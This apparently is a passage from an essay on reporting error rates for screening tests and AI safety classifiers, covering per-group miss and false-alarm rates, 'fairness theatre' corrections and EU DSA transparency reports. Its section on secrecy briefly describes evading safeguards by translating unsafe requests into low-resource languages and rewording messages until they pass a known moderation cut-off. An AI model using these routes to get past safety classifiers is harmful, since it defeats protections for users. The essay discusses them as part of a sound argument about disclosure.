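A second stage with the same blind spot can undo this gain. If the long test catches only 70% of the cases that reach it in B, overall sensitivity is 59%, about the same as the short test alone at a cut-off of 1.0. The clinic would have fewer false alarms but miss about as many cases. This could happen if a man whose partner controls his life is flagged by his answers to a few borderline questions on the first test, but the second has no questions about control.

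A second test cannot find victims whom the first test misses. Kraanen and colleagues advise giving the CTS2 to every patient who answers yes to any of their four questions. In their own samples, 87 of 197 patients would have gone on to the CTS2, including 67 of the 82 victims. The other 15 victims would have been missed.

Many automated systems use the model's confidence to choose cases for human review, which can miss errors made with high confidence. MiniMax, one of Wang and Song's four models, output a confidence of at least 0.9 for 84% of its errors. Reviewers who saw only answers below 0.9 would miss those errors.

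The choice of second stage matters. In tests by Sabadin and colleagues, the small Qwen3Guard model missed 72% of implicit hate in romanised Hindi, and the large one missed 77%. An operator who used the large model to confirm the small one's flags would catch at most 23%, because both models would have to flag a sentence.

The toxicity classifier missed only 19% of the same hateful sentences but flagged 58% of the harmless ones. Suppose native speakers reviewed everything it flagged and judged 92% of each kind correctly, in line with their balanced accuracy in that study. The two stages together would catch about 75% of the hateful sentences and wrongly flag about 5% of the harmless ones. The speakers would have to read more than half of the harmless test sentences, though the classifier should flag ordinary messages less often than sentences designed to resemble hate.

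## How to report a correction without hiding the gap

An operator that lowers the cut-off for one group can truthfully report that its test catches the same share of cases in every group, even if that group now gets far more false alarms. A report can also mislead by merging a small group's results with those of a large one. If the report omits the figures from before the correction, readers can't tell whether the badly served group gained or the other group lost.

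### Six corrections at an Ontario college

Many colleges buy software that predicts which new students will not finish their programme, so that advisers can offer them help. A college usually can't change the vendor's model, only adjust its predictions. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested such adjustments in *Fairness Theatre*. They built a similar model from 168,550 student records at a college in Ontario, treated it as a closed product, and applied six published correction methods to its output. On 42,138 records held back for testing, the corrections shifted disparities between groups but did not consistently reduce them.

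The study's error labels are the reverse of those in a screen for students who need help. A "positive" is a student predicted to succeed, so a "false positive" is a struggling student (one who did not finish in the permitted time) who never appears on an adviser's list. In screening terms, that is a missed case. A "false negative" is a successful student marked as at risk, which is a false alarm in a screen. The table gives the results for two of the six methods in screening terms.

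| | Struggling women missed | Struggling men missed | Successful women flagged | Successful men flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 56.1% | 40.6% | 3.4% | 6.9% |
| Modification with Bias Scores | 83.7% | 73.4% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Group-balanced conformal prediction | 12.1% | 11.8% | 40.7% | 36.5% |

Modification with Bias Scores changes selected predictions until successful men and women are nearly equally likely to be predicted correctly. It cut the gap in false alarms from 3.5 percentage points to 0.3 and the gap in missed students from 15.5 points to 10.3. But it also missed far more struggling students of both sexes, which a report that gave only the gaps would hide. It changed 4,842 predictions, and the published rates imply that about 3,400 of these changes took a struggling student off the advisers' lists.

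The study's version of group-balanced conformal prediction uses separate cut-offs to flag about half of each group. A report that gave only sensitivity would show 88% for both sexes but omit that the method wrongly flagged about four in ten successful students. McConvey and colleagues estimate that at a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have to contact about 100 students in the first weeks of term. A college with many more advisers might accept that, but it would need both the sensitivity and the false-positive rate to decide.

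Two other methods, Reject Option and Bias Mitigation, favoured international students, who were already ahead, because McConvey and colleagues had set the methods up to treat the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. The model already predicted success for 92% of international students, compared with 76% of domestic students. Bias Mitigation changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and raised the share of struggling international students the model missed from 56% to 77%. This literature calls a prediction of success "favourable", but it doesn't benefit a student who needs help.

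A correction can also leave every prediction unchanged, as one method did for gender. A college that announced such a correction without counting how many decisions changed would get credit for an unchanged system.

Merging a small group into a larger one can hide the small group's error rate. The test data included 42 students of unknown gender, 18 of whom succeeded. Before correction, the model wrongly flagged 6 of those 18, or 33%, with a Wilson interval of 16% to 56%. Even the lower end is well above the rates for women and men, but adding these students to either group would barely change that group's rate. The unknown category combines non-binary students, students who declined to answer and students with missing records.

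McConvey and colleagues call a correction "fairness theatre" when it brings the published measures for different groups closer together while the errors that affect people persist or get worse. They don't assume that anyone means to deceive. The exact rates come from their own model and could differ in a vendor's product, but any report that gives the gaps between groups without each group's rates can mislead in the same way.

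### A minimum report

The table below gives the minimum information a reader needs, using groups A, B and C from the worked example. B's scores separate cases from non-cases less well than A's. The only problem with C's scores is that they are too low.

| Group | Confirmed cases | Miss rate at shared cut-off of 1.0 | AUC | Cut-off in use | Miss rate now | False-alarm rate now | Precision now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
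| A | 50 | 16% | 0.92 | 1.0 | 16% | 16% | 22% |
| B | 50 | 42% | 0.80 | 0.2 | 16% | 42% | 9.5% |
| C | 50 | 42% | 0.92 | 0.2 | 16% | 16% | 22% |

B and C have the same miss rates before and after the correction, so a report with only those columns would make the correction look equally effective for both. But after the correction, B has a higher false-alarm rate because the test separates cases from non-cases less well in B, as its lower AUC shows. Moving B's cut-off again would therefore only trade one kind of error for the other. Precision is also lower in B, but in real data that could just mean that cases were rarer there.

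B's disadvantage appears in the false-alarm column only because the operator chose to equalise misses. At the shared cut-off, A and B have equal false-alarm rates, and the disadvantage appears in the miss rate instead. A report therefore needs both error rates, whichever one the operator has equalised. AUC shows the difference in either case, but for a yes-or-no test it adds no information to those two rates.

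Reporting the miss rate at the shared cut-off lets readers see whether the operator closed the gap by levelling down, which means missing more cases in the group the test served better. If the operator had raised A's cut-off until A's miss rate matched B's, A's row would show a rise from 16% to 42%. If the table has room for one more column, the most useful addition would be the false-alarm rate at the shared cut-off, which was 16% in B and 4% in C. Readers could then see how many false alarms the correction caused.

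These figures come from an invented distribution, so they have no uncertainty intervals. In a real sample of 1,000 people per group, 8 misses among 50 cases would give an interval of 8% to 29% for the miss rate, which is too wide to establish that the groups' miss rates are equal. The false-alarm rates would be much more precise because they are based on the 950 non-cases in each group, with intervals of 14% to 18% in A and 39% to 45% in B. A sample of this size could therefore show that B has a higher false-alarm rate without confirming that the correction equalised the miss rates.

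Sabadin and colleagues propose that reports on safety classifiers give the gap between the best- and worst-served languages as a headline result. They also want reports to include each language's false-negative and false-positive rates, with the number of cases and uncertainty intervals, and to state who labelled the messages and how they settled disagreements. The individual rates are essential because a gap can shrink while the service gets worse, as happened at the Ontario college for struggling students of both sexes.

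### Checklists for studies and models

STARD 2015 is a 30-item checklist for medical researchers reporting on tests. The items include a table of test results against the reference standard, estimates of accuracy with confidence intervals, and the reason for each cut-off, including whether the researchers chose it in advance. Another item is how severe the condition was among the cases, which helps readers judge case mix.

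Researchers following STARD should report any analysis they did of how accuracy varied, but they don't have to do one or give separate results for men and women. The Dutch addiction-clinic study, which pooled men and women, could have met this STARD item without showing whether its screen missed more men.

Software for correcting a model has less complete documentation. Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *BiMi Sheets*, looked up 20 correction methods from five toolkits and could not find which definition of fairness three of the methods were designed to meet. They propose a standard information sheet that states a method's definition of fairness, the kinds of group it can handle and any guarantee it offers. A college could learn from such a sheet that a method assumes the smallest group is disadvantaged. But the sheet describes the method in general, so the college would still have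 to measure what happened to its own students.

Developers also publish model cards, which Defrance and colleagues describe as short documents that report a model's performance under a variety of conditions. AI companies' system cards are similar but cover a whole product. A system card could include the minimum report for the product's safety classifiers, as long as it reported their errors separately from the chatbot's. If a chatbot refuses a harmful request in Bangla that the classifier let through, the product has worked, but the classifier has missed a case. A customer who used that classifier with a different chatbot would need to know about such misses.

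Results by type of harm can't replace results by group. OpenAI publishes figures for each category of its moderation model, such as self-harm intent, but a customer can't use them to work out the miss rate in any one language.

### What large platforms disclose in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further than STARD because it requires results by language. Article 15 requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Article 42, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million users in the EU, to break those indicators down by each official EU language.

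Platforms using the template in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) report accuracy, precision and recall (sensitivity). The template has no field for the number of test cases, an uncertainty interval or a cut-off. False-alarm rates are optional, and platforms should describe differences between demographic categories only "where possible". A platform can therefore fill in every numeric field without comparing men with women or adults with teenagers.

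Reports can also leave out languages that are not official in any EU member state. In Sabadin and colleagues' tests, guard models did worst in romanised Hindi and Arabic. Many people in Europe speak these languages, but neither is among the EU's 24 official languages.

The first reports in this format appeared in February 2026 and the next round in August, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) checked the first round for the eight largest social media platforms in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. At most four platforms had reported accuracy by language. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages, X covered seven, and the fourth, LinkedIn, is uncertain because the paper gives conflicting accounts of it. Snapchat reported by country and said it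 does not generally track the language of content. TikTok and YouTube also reported by country, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

The overall figures are hard to compare because the platforms seem to have tested their systems on very different samples. Accuracy $a$, sensitivity $s$ and precision $v$ together determine the share $p$ of harmful items in a sample. Wrong decisions consist of misses, $p(1-s)$, and false alarms, $ps(1-v)/v$. Setting their sum equal to $1-a$ gives

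$$p=\frac{1-a}{(1-s)+s(1-v)/v}$$

The last column applies this formula to the figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected, assuming that each platform used the standard definitions and a single sample:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Sensitivity | Implied share of harmful items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
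| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |

Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100% even though its systems missed almost half of the harmful items. YouTube's systems missed nearly all the harmful items on its platform, and a classifier that flagged nothing would have had about the same accuracy. YouTube's sensitivity of 0.15% is so low that the company may have defined the term unusually. Snapchat's three figures cannot all come from the same sample, because its precision and sensitivity would put accuracy at about 89% or higher.

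If TikTok used a sample, almost all the items in it must have been harmful. Social Media Today describes the 93.8% as the share of violating content on which TikTok's automated systems acted without human review. If TikTok counted only violations it had found, the figure leaves out those that its software and staff both missed, and true sensitivity could be much lower. The template may encourage this, because it calls for recall "for automatically removed content". TikTok could calculate precision from removed content alone, but to calculate sensitivity it would also have to check content that stayed up.

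Outsiders can't fill these gaps from the EU's public database of moderation decisions. *Trading nuance for scale*, a study of that database, notes that platforms need not record the language of the content they moderated. In *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), the European Commission welcomes the fact that it is now easier to compare how many decisions platforms make about, for example, scams, but a low number of decisions in one language could mean either little harm or many misses. A worldwide figure such as the "global enforcement precision" in Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) doesn't measure misses in any language.

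A Danish review of the eight platforms' reports, Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati's *Ugennemsigtige rapporter peger på huller i techgiganters indholdsmoderation* (2026), concluded that the platforms give unequal priority to the EU's languages and described the reports as offering limited insight.

The European rules require platforms to keep every version of a report public for at least five years and to explain any substantive change in how they calculate their numbers. Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026), for example, is an April revision of a February report, which Snap kept available. But the template doesn't require results from before and after a change of cut-off, so readers would have to compare successive reports and guess what had caused any difference.

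### The case against publishing

People trying to get past a safety classifier could use a table of its miss rates by language to choose which language to write in. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers translated unsafe English requests into languages with little training data. The share that got past a chatbot's safeguards rose from under 1% to 79%.

That experiment also weakens the argument for secrecy, because the researchers found the gap using only translations, which an abuser can also get. Customers and ordinary users are less likely to run such tests, so secrecy mostly keeps the information from people who might choose a better tool or add human reviewers. Secrecy may also remove pressure to improve. Sabadin and colleagues point to Myanmar, where a human-rights assessment ordered by Facebook found that its efforts up to 2018 were too weak to keep people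 from inciting violence on the platform.

Publishing the exact cut-off is riskier than publishing the error rates. Any developer can get scores from OpenAI's moderation model, so an abuser who knew a platform's cut-off on those scores could reword a message until it passed. A platform could publish its error rates, say which groups have separate cut-offs, and give the cut-offs themselves only to auditors. It could also wait a few weeks to publish a newly found gap while it fixes it. Clinics have less reason to keep their cut-offs secret, since those for HITS and the PVS are already public.

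Another objection is that figures by group can stigmatise the people in it. Readers may conclude from a high number of flags in one language that its speakers are hateful, or from low precision among men that men exaggerate abuse. Error rates are safer to publish than counts of flagged people, because they measure the test's mistakes. The number of confirmed cases needs a note on how researchers chose the sample, or readers may mistake it for prevalence.

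McConvey and colleagues warn that a wrongly flagged student may feel singled out as someone who does not belong. Publishing the false-alarm rate would at least let students and advisers know how often a flag is wrong, and withholding it would not spare the student that feeling.

Very small groups raise a stronger concern, because someone could identify a person by combining several tables. The row for 42 students of unknown gender might be too revealing for a single college to publish. The college could pool several years of data for that group or say that the group is too small to assess. Either is better than adding those students to another group, which would imply that someone had checked how well the system serves them.

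Companies also have a commercial reason to stay silent, since a system can look worse on an honest test than on an easy one. Facebook reported a sensitivity of 52% and TikTok 93.8%, but we can't tell from these figures which platform misses more, because Facebook's sample seems to have contained mostly harmless items and TikTok's mostly harmful ones. Honest companies would be at less of a disadvantage if a common rule required every platform to test on a random sample that included content it had left up, and to state how many harmful items the sample contained in each language.
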